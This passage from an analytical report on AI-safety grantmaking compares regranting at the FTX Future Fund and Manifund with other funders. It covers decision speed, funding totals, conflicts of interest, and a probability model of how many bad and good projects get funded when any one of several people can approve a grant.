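Budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, with more near the low end, and expired after six months. Regrantors found the projects, dealt with the people running them and were responsible for the quality of the work. Staff then checked for possible harm, conflicts of interest, side effects on the effective altruism community and fit with the fund's charitable purposes, usually replying within 72 hours. They were less willing to approve grants to organisations that effective altruist donors already supported, because they wanted the program to find new ones.

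The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund later supported a project the regrantor had started. Regrantors who did well could also get a larger budget.

These rules gave regrantors some reason to spend money on weak projects. Suppose a regrantor had $200,000 left in the final week and only one mediocre idea. Staff mainly screened for harm, so the grant would probably go through, and it would add to the volume on which the regrantor's pay depended. The payment for quality discouraged this, although regrantors could earn it partly by guessing what the fund's staff would like, much as SFF's speculators have to guess recommenders' preferences. The pressure to spend can't have been very strong, because by mid-June more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had used up their budgets and received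 more.

### How regranting compared with the fund's other channels

The fund's staff reported on its first few months in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022). They compared regranting with an open call, which attracted more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and with grants to projects that they had found themselves.

| Channel | Grants | Total | Average grant | Grants under $50,000 |
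|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | 110 |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | $377,000 | 6 |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | 3 |

The staff were most excited about regranting. They wouldn't otherwise have known about most of the projects the regrantors funded, which seemed to them about as good as those they funded in other ways. One regrantor came across a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student, and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and Leach accepted it instead of a pending offer from a law firm. The staff-led grants also seemed good, but the staff thought the best of those projects would mostly have found money anyway.

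The fund also estimated that about 80% of the money went to regrants that it would probably have been happy to make without deferring to the regrantor. This suggests that regrantors were useful mainly for finding projects, and less for judging them differently. But because the estimate is a share of the money, it is very weak evidence about the small grants. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more, including $5 million for a research assistant built by the nonprofit Ought, accounted for about three-quarters of the money. The 110 grants under $50,000 came to $2 million, or about 6%, so the staff could have had doubts about every one of them and still arrived at 80%.

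Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. Regrants were also smaller on average, so if the estimate is right, staff spent less than a quarter as much time on each regrant as on each open-call grant. These figures exclude the regrantors' own hours. A commenter asked about this, and another replied that a fair comparison would be hard anyway, because an open call takes far more of the applicants' time.

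The open call may not have been a fair test. The staff had hoped it would attract technology founders from outside effective altruism, and were disappointed when most of the interesting applications came from people already in the field. One commenter pointed out that three weeks was a short time for an outsider with a full-time job to hear about the call and work out a fundable project. The staff had also spent much of their time debating borderline applications, and thought they could spend less time on this if they ran the call again.

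The program's designers made all of these judgements only a few months after it began. They planned a more systematic review in October. Another commenter suggested that they reassess projects a few years later, including ones they had refused, and use the randomness in how they chose regrantors to learn which kinds of people made better grants. FTX collapsed in November, and no such review seems to have appeared.

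### Secret regrantors

The fund didn't publish its regrantors' names. When a reader of the June update asked for a list sorted by subject, others objected that regrantors would get too many requests. Applicants could also tailor a proposal to whichever regrantor seemed easiest to persuade. One commenter knew a former grantmaker who had left the role partly because so many people flattered them.

Secrecy made it hard for a stranger to get a regrant, and hard for outsiders to notice if regrantors were favouring their friends. The open call had given strangers another way to seek funding, but in June the fund said it had no plans to repeat it in the next few months. By then, someone who knew neither the staff nor a regrantor had little chance of getting money.

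### When the donor collapsed

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned, warning that they probably could not honour many of the grants they had promised. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that about $90 million in promised grants would never arrive (*Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire*).

Korbinian Kettnaker had started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October, expecting $158,000 from the fund. His college gave him until 31 January to find other money. He couldn't, so he asked to put his place on hold and left the next day.

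People who had already received their grants risked having to return the money. In a US bankruptcy, the company's lawyers can try to recover payments made in the 90 days before the filing, which in this case meant from mid-August. They can sometimes go back two years, though such claims are harder to prove. The health charity 1Day Sooner received $350,000 in August and decided not to spend it for the time being. The Logic's *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K* reported that the University of Toronto was giving back its whole grant. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Long-Term Future Fund, eventually repaid $26.8 million, which according to its *EV updates* was everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

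Small grantees fared better, but had to wait a long time to be sure of it. Molly's *FTX Examiner Report* relayed a court-appointed examiner's finding that FTX had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing any of them. Its lawyers had concluded that the smallest donations would cost more to recover than they were worth. Many people with grants under $50,000 had nevertheless received letters demanding the money. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explained that most could relax only after the deadline for new claims passed in November 2024. One grantee who commented on that post then gave the entire grant to charity.

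The program had divided its decisions among more than 100 people, but every budget came from the same fortune, so regrantors could make up for each other's blind spots about projects but not for the donor's failure. They had little chance of discovering the fraud, since large investors with far more resources had missed it. At least two organisations turned down FTX's money after looking into it. Our World in Data declined $7.5 million and the research organisation MITRE declined $485,000, though neither explained why.

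The damage also reached groups that had never taken FTX's money. Open Philanthropy paused most of its grantmaking on long-term risks, except for urgent requests, while the Long-Term Future Fund had more applicants and less money to give them. Open Philanthropy invited applications from affected FTX grantees working in its areas, and it later gave $753,162 to help individual grantees with career changes. That is small compared with the missing $90 million, but it excludes Open Philanthropy's separate grants to affected organisations.

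A grantee who had the full amount in the bank by July 2022 was also much safer than one waiting for an instalment. Fortune (2022) reported that the news organisation ProPublica had received only the first part of a $5 million grant from another Bankman-Fried charity, with the rest due in 2023 and 2024. Manifund raises its regranting money before regrantors promise it to anyone, so a grantee doesn't depend on a donor making another payment, though a court might still demand past donations back if the donor goes bankrupt.

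### One grant through Manifund

Manifund is the charitable arm of Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company that had received a $1 million investment through FTX's regranting program. Manifund took up regranting in 2023, and an early version of its website credited the Future Fund with pioneering the model. It had two staff, one part-time, and wrote in its *OpenPhil Grant Application* that it hoped to give new regrantors $50,000 to $400,000 each.

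One example of the process is the $7,200 that Joel Becker, a regrantor, gave to Rob Long in October 2023. The money comes from donors, who can support the whole program, increase the budget of a regrantor they trust, or nominate a regrantor themselves. Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5% towards its running costs.

Becker then found the project. Long was an expert on AI consciousness with good contacts at the leading AI companies. He wanted to ask a company for a desk, access to its models and a very small amount of engineering time, but he wasn't sure whether he should. Becker thought this was "preposterous" and offered to pay for five weeks of Long's time so he could do research instead of applying for jobs.

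A Manifund regrantor can write a proposal for someone who hasn't applied, or fund one that an applicant has posted on the site. Ordinary donors can only fund posted proposals. For each regrant, Manifund publishes the names of the regrantor and recipient, a description of the project, the amount and the regrantor's reasons.

Manifund's staff then check that the grant is legal and serves a charitable purpose. They accept individuals, registered charities and, after further checks, companies, but not political campaigns. They can veto a grant for any reason, though Manifund says it defers strongly to its regrantors. The recipient signs an agreement to use the money only for charitable purposes and requests a withdrawal, which Manifund sends by bank transfer. At the start, Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation.

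### Local, small and early

In its 2025 announcement, Manifund advised regrantors to make grants that were "local, small & fast", and Long's grant closely fits that description.

A local grant goes to someone the regrantor knows about through work or friends but the large funders haven't noticed. If Coefficient Giving would have paid for the project anyway, the regrant mostly saves Coefficient money. Manifund's donors aren't keen to do that, but Manifund told regrantors not to worry about it too much, because a large funder may know about a project and still misjudge it.

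An organisation's size is a rough sign of whether large funders have noticed it, since one that has raised more than $1 million probably has a public record and someone in charge of fundraising. Manifund was therefore less excited when Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, gave money to the MATS mentoring program than when he supported people he had mentored there, who had less money and were less well known. A grant for travel or computing time is also more useful if it comes early, while an established organisation can usually wait for a slower funder with more money to cover its yearly budget.

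Regrantors also have to ask why a project still needs money. Funders may have overlooked it, or several careful ones may have turned it down. When Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave $60,000 to a fellowship for people who blog about AI, he wrote that funders had overlooked the project, so its lack of money wasn't a sign that they had found something wrong with it. Regrantors can judge this more easily in their own field than in one they know only slightly.

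Regrantors have followed the advice in most of their grants, but less so with most of the money. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants in the 2025 cycle, from April 2025 to June 2026. Half were for $6,000 or less, and some paid for little more than a trip to present a poster. But the ten grants of $50,000 or more made up over 40% of the money. Forethought, which researches how society should prepare for superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, received $135,000 from four.

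Both were already well known, but a well-known organisation can still be short of money. Lauren Mangla gave Lightcone $50,000 partly because she thought it found it harder than most to raise money from the usual funders. This may be a good reason for a grant, but it doesn't depend on local knowledge, since any donor who follows the field could have reached the same conclusion.

### What the public explanations are good for

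Manifund publishes its regrantors' reasons so that outsiders can object to a grant and donors can see which regrantors have chosen well. The explanations also help projects raise more money. Nanda gave Gavin Leech $8,000 to start a review of AI safety research in 2024. According to Manifund, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that mentioned the grant led Coefficient Giving to pay for the rest.

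The explanations vary a lot. Becker's case for Long described the opportunity and the obstacle clearly enough for a stranger to disagree with it. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, explained his $100,000 grant to Forethought in two sentences, saying that its work had suggested new research areas to him and his collaborators and that it should keep going. This is useful testimony from an expert, but donors can't learn from it what Forethought would do with another $100,000.

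Public comments can also make support for a project look more independent than it is. Hubinger was the first to fund Timaeus, a new research group, in 2023. Two other regrantors, Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd, then added money because he had endorsed it. A donor who sees three regrantors on the page therefore has weaker evidence than three independent opinions would provide.

Some grants need to stay private, for example because the applicant doesn't want their employer to know they plan to leave, or because the project involves information that would be dangerous to publish. Manifund doesn't make private grants, and advises regrantors on its website to send such projects to the Long-Term Future Fund, SFF or Open Philanthropy. That advice is less useful now that the Long-Term Future Fund is closing, since neither of the others is well suited to a lone researcher who needs a small grant.

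### Three years of Manifund grants

By mid-2026, Manifund's 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects, totaling $5.1 million. The average grant was about $15,000, a twelfth of the average at the FTX Future Fund. The average project received about $25,000, because regrantors often fund the same project together or give to it more than once.

The cohorts before 2025 made 185 of these grants, worth about $3.1 million. About a fifth of the money went to three projects. Three regrantors gave $335,000 to Apollo Research between August and December 2023. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $190,000 in January 2024 for a test of AI models' knowledge of how to make dangerous weapons. Timaeus received $143,000.

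Manifund had raised $2.25 million for 2025 when it announced its first ten regrantors, each with a budget of at least $100,000. It looked for people with good taste in projects and enough free time to find them, and for people who would reach new places and subjects. It mostly avoided professional grantmakers, who already had money to direct. Several of the ten had received Manifund grants themselves, or worked at organisations that had.

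Manifund later counted 13 regrantors who gave away $2 million between them. Nanda and Becker directed about $800,000 of this. Kidd, who runs MATS, made 38 grants averaging less than $6,000. Three of the ten people in the announcement don't appear in the list of grants, which suggests that regrantors need time as well as good judgement. The FTX program had a worse record by June 2022, though its regrantors had been at work for only a few months.

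Manifund suggests that regrantors spend at least five hours a month, or 60 hours a year, on regranting. With a budget of $100,000 and grants of $15,000, this comes to about nine hours per grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers had about 11 hours for each grant they made in their busiest year, but they spent much of that time on applications they rejected. A regrantor can use those hours to look for projects and talk to the people running them.

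### Funding friends and colleagues

A regrantor with useful local knowledge about people usually has personal ties to them. Hubinger knew more about the people he had mentored than almost any other funder could, but he also had reasons unrelated to the donor's aims to want them to succeed. If Manifund banned grants to people with personal ties to the regrantor, it would lose many of the grants it values most.

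The FTX Future Fund dealt with conflicts of interest by requiring regrantors to disclose them to its staff, who could refuse the grant. When a donor asked whether regrantors could fund people they knew, leopold and Beckstead (2022), in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, replied that they could, and that a wide circle of acquaintances was part of what made a good regrantor. The donor had proposed marking such grants clearly and staking more of the regrantor's reputation on them, which would have been hard while the fund kept its regrantors' names secret.

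Manifund lets regrantors fund their own projects, though its staff examine such grants more closely before paying. Regrantors can also disclose conflicts of interest on its public pages. When Mangla funded Lightcone, she noted that she worked for the AI Futures Project, which had been collaborating with Lightcone. Thomas Larsen, who also works for the AI Futures Project, added a conflict note to his $10,000 grant to Lightcone.

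Readers can spot other links only if they already know who works where. In May 2025, three regrantors each gave $5,000 to the AI 2027 team, the organisation of Larsen, a regrantor in the same cohort. The sums were small and the grants may well have been good. But regrantors in the same program have some reason to be generous to each other's projects, and Manifund's rule about regrantors' own projects doesn't cover their colleagues' projects.

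Open Philanthropy had a more demanding system. Its grant investigators listed their relatives, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and mentees, and updated the lists every year. Staff could compare the lists with proposed grants, so less depended on whether an investigator remembered to mention a friendship. Manifund could easily ask the same of 22 people. However, Open Philanthropy kept these disclosures internal, whereas anyone can read the notes on Manifund and complain.

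Manifund's staff also have conflicts of interest. Austin Chen, who helps run Manifund, is one of its regrantors, and he has approved a project and funded it at the same time. This is public, and most of his grants are small, but approval is a weaker check when the person giving it has already decided that the project is good.

### Smaller budgets and self-funded regrantors

Manifund hoped to raise $5 million for 2026 and planned to give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 others. It later listed 34 people it would like as regrantors, not all of whom had agreed, and said that with $2 million it would give each of them $50,000. The list includes Leopold Aschenbrenner and Avital Balwit, who both worked at the FTX Future Fund.

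Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. If people do use their best ideas first, dividing $1.7 million into budgets of $50,000 for 34 people should fund better projects than giving 17 people $100,000 each. But every regrantor needs time to learn the job and stay in touch with grantees, however small the budget. Someone who spends 60 hours a year giving away $50,000 in grants of $15,000 uses about 18 hours on each. That is a lot of time for an AI researcher, unless they come across most of the projects through their work.

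Manifund mostly avoided professional grantmakers in 2025, but in 2026 it invited people from Coefficient Giving and Longview, which advises large donors. It reasoned that these grantmakers see projects too small or too odd for their employers to support.

In a larger change, some regrantors will spend their own money. Many of Manifund's best regrantors have worked at AI companies, and some can now sell their shares. Anyone with at least $50,000 to give in 2026 can become a self-funded regrantor. They choose the grants, while Manifund acts as fiscal sponsor, gets agreements signed and pays the recipients. This helps donors who use donor-advised funds, most of which pay only established charities. Without Manifund, an independent researcher would have to find a fiscal sponsor before accepting a gift from one of these funds.

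Regrantors can also make loans and investments. Jueyan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, has used Manifund to invest in the companies Equistamp ($400,000) and Seldon ($350,000), and to lend $400,000 to the research group Ink & Switch. If the money comes back, Manifund generally returns it to the regrantor's account for further grants. These deals are far larger than an ordinary regrant. A loan suits only a project that expects some income.

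A person who gives away their own savings isn't really regranting, since nobody has delegated a budget to them. Manifund's most important decision used to be whom to trust with other people's money. Self-funded regrantors need wealth more than expertise, although someone at an AI company may well have both. But they bring new money to the field, and if they choose badly, they waste their own money.

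Their employers create another kind of conflict. Hubinger and Tristan Hume, who both work at Anthropic, were among those who funded Apollo Research in 2023, and Apollo has since tested models for Anthropic. The grants probably helped build useful outside scrutiny. But if testing groups come to depend on gifts from employees of the companies they test, they may hesitate to publish findings that would upset those donors. The field would also be relying again on fortunes tied to a few companies. These donors are at least separate people with their own cash, so a fall in one company's share price would reduce future gifts without cancelling grants Manifund had already paid.

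Leo Gao, an AI researcher, used the self-funded arrangement to run a microgrant program. He sent Manifund a document describing his plan, asked for help with the logistics, and launched the program the same day. He wanted unusual, ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate to support, rather than routine academic papers. By the time Manifund described the program in 2026, he had made ten grants of $10,000 each, mostly for technical AI safety work. Because all the grants are the same size, Gao only has to decide yes or no, and applicants have no reason to inflate their budgets.

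BlueDot Impact's rapid grants serve similar applicants, but an organisation makes them, not an individual with a personal budget. Manifund recommends both these grants and Zhang's fund to people who need a quick answer. If one of these funders rejects an applicant, they can therefore try another without waiting for a funding round.

The number of programs is growing faster than the number of people judging projects for them. In 2026, three of Manifund's regrantors (Kidd, Leech and Marcus Abramovitch) became the first reviewers for a separate $1 million round, which can import proposals from Manifund with one click. An applicant who failed to convince them at Manifund may be reviewed by the same three people in that round.

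## How quickly the money arrived, and how much of it there was

An applicant may have to wait for the next funding round, then for a decision, and then for the funder to complete its checks and send the money. Funders mostly advertise how fast they decide, but a fund that decides in a week and takes two months to pay gets money to the applicant later than one that decides in a month and pays the next day.

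### From application to payment

The table compares the channels at each of these points. "Promised" means the funder states a time without supporting figures, and "measured" means an average, a median or a pair of actual dates. Several figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026, updated 1 November), a digest of AI safety funders that also covers Manifund itself.

| Channel | Wait for a round | Decision | Checks and payment |
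|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | None | One to three months to investigate, then a week or two to approve (promised) | Median of 22 days for individuals and US charities in 2024 (measured) |
| SFF main round | Up to a year | 161 days from deadline to announcement in 2026 (measured) | By the end of 2026 (promised) |
| SFF speculation grant | None | A few weeks to a month (promised) | About 20 business days for a charity, sometimes one to three months more (promised) |
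| Lightcone Commons | Up to three months at launch, one month later on (promised) | Two months (promised); 70 days or less for one grantee (measured) | Up to two months (promised) |
| Long-Term Future Fund | None | Median of 29 days, January 2022 to April 2023 (measured) | – |
| Transformative AI Fund | None | Six to eight weeks (promised) | – |
| Manifund regrant | None | Up to the regrantor | Under a week when necessary (promised) |
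| BlueDot rapid grant | None | Average of 5 days (measured) | – |
| BlueDot career transition grant | None | Average of 12 days (measured) | – |

The main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is the slowest. SFF closed applications on 22 April 2026, announced its recommendations on 30 September and expected to pay before the end of the year. An organisation that applied on the last day waited more than five months for an answer and may wait more than eight for the money. One that missed the deadline by a day has to wait for the next main round and, if that round follows the same calendar, will get an answer 17 months after the deadline it missed.

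An SFF recommendation doesn't guarantee payment. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommendation three days after announcing it because of the recipient's public statements. The recipient had already received a speculation grant.

Speculation grants are much faster than the round, but the decision accounts for only about half the wait. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, most applicants hear back within a few weeks to a month, and a charity then gets its money about 20 business days later, so the whole process takes roughly two months. Checks by the donor-advised fund that pays the grant can add one to three months, and background checks on companies can take just as long. A slow speculation grant can therefore take as long as an ordinary grant from Coefficient Giving, although Habryka may still be right that the decision is unusually quick.

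The Long-Term Future Fund's median wait of 29 days looks good for part-time managers handling a rapidly growing number of applications. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal also gave a mean of 54 days for the fund's whole history and admitted that a few people had waited a very long time. If both figures described the same applications, the slower half would have waited at least 79 days on average. They cover different periods, so 79 days is only a rough guide to how long an unlucky applicant waited.

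Applicants complained about broken promises as well as long waits. The fund promised on its website to answer within eight weeks, and a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that it could miss both that deadline and the applicant's own. An applicant to its sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, wrote that the managers had promised a decision in a month and still hadn't made one after almost five. People plan around the date they are given, so a false date can do more damage than a later, accurate one. This applicant had put new projects on hold while waiting.

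Bergal changed the application form to warn people that the fund might miss their deadlines, and advised anyone with an urgent request to apply elsewhere too. The fund may still have been quick by the standards of ordinary philanthropy. One experienced fundraiser guessed that a funder taking even two months to respond was faster than four in five foundations.

Average response times can also leave out applicants who are still waiting. If a fund has answered nine applicants in 20 days each, and a tenth applicant has been waiting for 150 days, its average response time is 20 days. Counting everyone who applied in a given month, answered or not, would avoid this.

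Career transition funding, which supports people while they retrain for AI safety work, offers the best direct comparison between a large foundation and a fast channel. In July 2026, Coefficient promised these applicants a decision within six weeks, according to that month's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. In September it handed the program to BlueDot, whose own career grants take 12 days on average. The true difference is probably smaller, because six weeks was meant as an upper limit and 12 days is an average. For the same reason, the Transformative AI Fund's six to eight weeks doesn't mean that it is slower than the Long-Term Future Fund was, though in November the fund warned of longer delays on its form.

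Manifund promises the fastest payment, but it counts the time from when a regrantor recommends a grant. Someone who posts a proposal may wait indefinitely, because no regrantor has to answer it. Regranting is very quick for people a regrantor already wants to fund, but other applicants may be better off with BlueDot, whose rapid grant form takes about 15 minutes to fill in.

### Many grants, little of the money

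Coefficient gave away far more than the other channels in 2025, but it made less than half of the grants.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants | Average grant | Share of money | Share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409.3 million | 232 | $1.76 million | 91% | 48% |
| SFF | $34.3 million | 88 | $390,000 | 8% | 18% |
| Manifund | $5.9 million | 144 | $41,000 | 1% | 30% |
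| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2 million | 20 | $58,000 | 0.3% | 4% |

Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund together made a third of the grants with 1.6% of the money. SFF's share is larger, but most of its money went through the slow annual round. Manifund's average grant is higher than the $15,000 for a typical regrant because it combines all the funding for a project into one grant and includes money from donors who aren't regrantors.

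These figures are approximate. Manifund took Coefficient's total from public lists, which change as staff add or reclassify grants. Coefficient says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, but the list for the entire fund that covers AI shows only $324.3 million. The rest of the $409.3 million total comes from a second fund, for opportunities related to global catastrophic risks. SFF's total includes some work unrelated to AI.

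Some money also appears twice when one funder pays another. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $1.75 million through Manifund in 2025, so adding its estimated $15 million to the table would count that $1.75 million twice. Coefficient granted BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and much of that may reappear as BlueDot's own grants. But even if Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund had given twice the amounts in the table, they would have provided only about 3% of the money.

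Small grants were unusually scarce in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund made only 20, compared with 263 in the year to March 2023, so it had nearly stopped making grants well before it announced its closure. BlueDot has since more than made up for the drop. By 1 November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million, almost all of them that year. That is more grants than the Long-Term Future Fund made in nine years. BlueDot's 1,181 rapid grants averaged about $3,000, and its 95 career transition grants averaged about $59,000.

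SFF also grew in 2026, because Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder. It recommended $63.1 million in its main round, more than twice the top of its estimate. Tallinn provided $34.1 million of that, almost exactly the total for 2025, and Moskovitz provided $29 million. As with Moskovitz's contribution to Lightcone Commons, some of his money might have reached AI safety through Coefficient anyway.

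Lightcone Commons expected its first round to grant about $45 million, nearly double the total of its July list, but large funders are growing just as fast. SFF, Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund provided about $57 million, or 10%, of the $566 million given in 2025 by all the funders in Manifund's digest. For 2026, the Transformative AI Fund replaces the Long-Term Future Fund in this group, and Lightcone Commons and BlueDot join it. Together these six are expected to give $172 million of the $1.85 billion total, or 9%. Many of these figures are rough forecasts, but the alternative channels don't seem to be taking over from the large foundations.

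### What is in short supply

More money or faster decisions lead to more useful work only if good projects are waiting for funding, and the people who run these channels disagree about whether that is the case.

Zvi Mowshowitz saw more good projects than there was money to fund. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, he reported that SFF had received even more high-quality applications than the year before, many from organisations growing beyond what the round could support (Mowshowitz 2025). He had written in 2024 that that year's round drew more than twice as many applications as the 2021 round he took part in. He lacked the time to investigate every promising application, and some would probably have looked worse if he had, so the surplus of good projects he saw partly reflects a shortage of evaluators' time.

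Small projects seem to have run short of money in 2026. The website grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for a $1 million round that closed in July. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33, at an average of about $30,000. Funding the other 58 at the same average would have cost roughly $1.8 million, less than 0.2% of what Coefficient planned to spend that year. Reviewers might have been stricter if every endorsement had cost money, but some of those 58 were very likely worth funding.

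Coefficient, by contrast, blamed a lack of grantmakers when it was recruiting them in May. Caleb Parikh doubted that evaluators' time was the main obstacle to spending billions well, and thought people who notice what others underrate were scarcer. The two views are compatible, because a new grantmaker can work through a queue of sensible applications without thinking of a project that nobody has proposed.

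EA Funds thinks the main shortage is of organisations that can use large sums, though it accepts that good founders are also hard to find. Manifund also sees a lack of good opportunities and wants regrantors to create them. Coefficient seems to agree, since in September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to start AI safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

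SFF's 2026 round gives some support to this view. The total rose by 84%, but the number of grants rose by only 31%, from 88 to 115. The average grant grew from $390,000 to $549,000, which accounts for more than half of the growth. Applications rose faster than grants, from about 120 to about 200, so the proportion funded fell from nearly three-quarters to a little under three-fifths. If many of the extra applicants had been clearly worth funding, the new money should have reached more of them.

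But the recommenders were also very short of time, and may have missed good projects or given more to organisations they already knew. Ethan Ashkie, who runs SFF's operating company, gave another explanation in September, saying that the process had caused confusion and delays and that his company hadn't gone ahead with some of the grants the recommenders wanted.

Nearly everyone in this dispute was offering a remedy for the shortage they described. EA Funds was raising money to start organisations, Manifund wanted donors to pay for regrantors, Coefficient was hiring, and Mowshowitz was encouraging people to donate. Parikh had less to gain, though he was explaining why he no longer wanted to spend time evaluating applications.

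They may all be right, but about different amounts of money. A funder with another $2 million could have spent it on small projects that reviewers had already endorsed. In a round the size of SFF's, evaluators need more time before anyone can tell how many good applicants are being turned away. A funder with billions to spend would soon run out of organisations large enough to take the money.

### A forecast of $37 billion a year

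The shortage of organisations would matter much more if AI companies' owners and employees gave away as much as some people expect. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimated that they would soon want to give an extra $37 billion to $100 billion a year. She started from three sources:

| Source | Calculation | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | $220 billion |
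| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of their 13% stake in a company worth $900 billion | $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | Donor-advised funds, adjusted for the higher valuation | $60 billion |

These add up to $370 billion, so giving away 10% a year would be $37 billion. If the companies doubled in value and donors gave 15%, it would be $111 billion, which Ransohoff rounds down to about $100 billion. She warns that the companies could stumble as FTX did, that their stock market listings could be delayed, and that donors might spend more cautiously. Her figures are also for what donors would like to give if they found enough that seemed worth funding.

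The result depends heavily on the 10%. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* pointed out that in earlier waves of new wealth, even the rich tended to give only about 1% to 1.5% a year. At that rate, $370 billion would yield $4 billion to $6 billion. That rate is probably too low for money that already belongs to a charity, since Ransohoff puts the usual payout of foundations at 5% to 9%. But the largest of her three sources, the OpenAI Foundation, has started slowly. It had paid out nearly $200 million by late September 2026, according to a report that Manifund cites, or less than 0.1% of the value she gives for its stake.

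Much of the money will also go to causes such as medical research. If a tenth of the lower estimate went to AI safety, that would be $3.7 billion a year, more than six times what all the funders in Manifund's digest gave in 2025. About 120 grantmakers could distribute that much if each moved $30 million a year, which is Coefficient's estimate for a new recruit. Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, or about $150,000 each. At that rate, distributing $3.7 billion a year would take some 24,000 regrantors, though Manifund calls regranting "way more scalable" than a foundation.

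Regrantors and small funds can't distribute money on that scale, but they can help start the organisations that would later use it. They would have to begin early, because organisations take years to grow. EA Funds cites Ransohoff's view, from May 2026, that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether enough organisations exist in time. EA Funds wants donors to spend more now in anticipation, as Coefficient did when it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommended global health charities from $175 million to $1 billion.

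The Transformative AI Fund is meant to do this for AI safety. By 1 November, nearly three months after its launch, EA Funds' public database showed no grants from it, though EA Funds hadn't yet published that quarter's grants for any of its funds.

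## What a single approver does to the rate of mistakes

One person's approval is enough for a speculation grant, a regrant or a direct grant on Lightcone Commons. When more people can each approve a grant alone, they are less likely to all miss a good project, but it is more likely that one of them funds a bad one.

Suppose n people can each approve a project alone, and each independently approves it with probability p. They all refuse with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one approves with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

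SFF has about 40 speculators. If each has a 5% chance of accepting a bad project, there is an 87% chance that at least one will accept it. If each has a 10% chance of accepting a good but unusual project, the chance that at least one will is 98.5%. A committee of six that needs a four-vote majority would refuse both projects almost every time.

| Chance that each person accepts | Any one of 6 can approve | Any one of 40 can approve | 4 of 6 must agree |
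|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 33% | Almost 0 |
| 5% (the bad project) | 26% | 87% | 0.009% |
| 10% (the unusual good project) | 47% | 98.5% | 0.13% |
| 60% | 99.6% | Almost 100% | 54% |

The committee is better at telling good projects from bad ones. It is about 15 times as likely to fund the unusual project as the bad one, while the 40 speculators are only 1.13 times as likely. But the committee would still fund the unusual project only about once in 800 tries, and it would have a nearly even chance of refusing a project that most people like.

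### Friends, budgets and unread applications

Speculators know each other and read many of the same things, so their decisions aren't independent. Suppose the 40 fall into eight circles of five friends, and friends always agree. That leaves only eight independent decisions, and the chance of funding drops to 34% for the bad project and 57% for the unusual one. If nobody in the group takes a line of research seriously, adding ten more people who think the same way won't get even a good project in that area funded.

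Few approvers look at every application, either. If ten of the 40 read each one, the bad project is approved 40% of the time and the unusual one 65%.

Limited budgets make people choosier. A regrantor with $50,000 who makes grants of $15,000 can fund only three projects, so they have to decide whether a project is among the best three of the year. This limit probably hurts bad projects more than good ones. It affects SFF's speculators less, because their budgets could cover small grants to far more applicants than they get.

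### When the extra grants are worth the mistakes

Take 100 projects that divide opinion, of which 10 are good and 90 are bad, with the same 10% and 5% chances as before. Forty independent approvers would fund nearly all the good ones and about 78 of the bad ones. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much a good project gains, after subtracting its cost, compared with what a bad one loses. If g is the share of projects that are good, the approvers break even when

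gain from a good project ÷ loss from a bad one = 0.88 × (1 − g) ÷ g

If 10% of projects are good, the gain has to be about 8 times the loss. If only 2% are good, it has to be 43 times the loss, and if half are good, it can be slightly less than the loss.

A $25,000 grant to a project that achieves nothing loses $25,000. If 10% of projects are good, each good one has to be worth about $200,000 more than it costs for the grants to break even. If the average bad project also did $500,000 of damage, that figure would rise to about $4.2 million.

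Forty approvers may also be too many. If the gain from a good project is exactly 8 times the loss from a bad one, 40 approvers barely break even. Eleven would fund about 7 good projects and 39 bad ones, for a net gain of 16 times the loss from one bad project. The first few approvers find most of the good projects, and later ones mostly add bad ones.

Supporters of fast grants think the best projects are worth far more than 8 times what the bad ones lose. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, gives an example in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026). Moving $1 million to a project ten times as good as the funder's bar creates $9 million of extra value, while stopping a $1 million grant to a project half as good as the bar saves only $500,000. Manifund's favourite example is its $143,000 in funding for Timaeus. *When you donate can matter more than where* calculates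 that if donors could own shares in charities, this money would have grown to $7.6 million, which is more than all of Manifund's regranting had cost. However, that calculation is based on how much later funders gave, so it assumes they were right about what the work was worth.

### The unilateralist's curse

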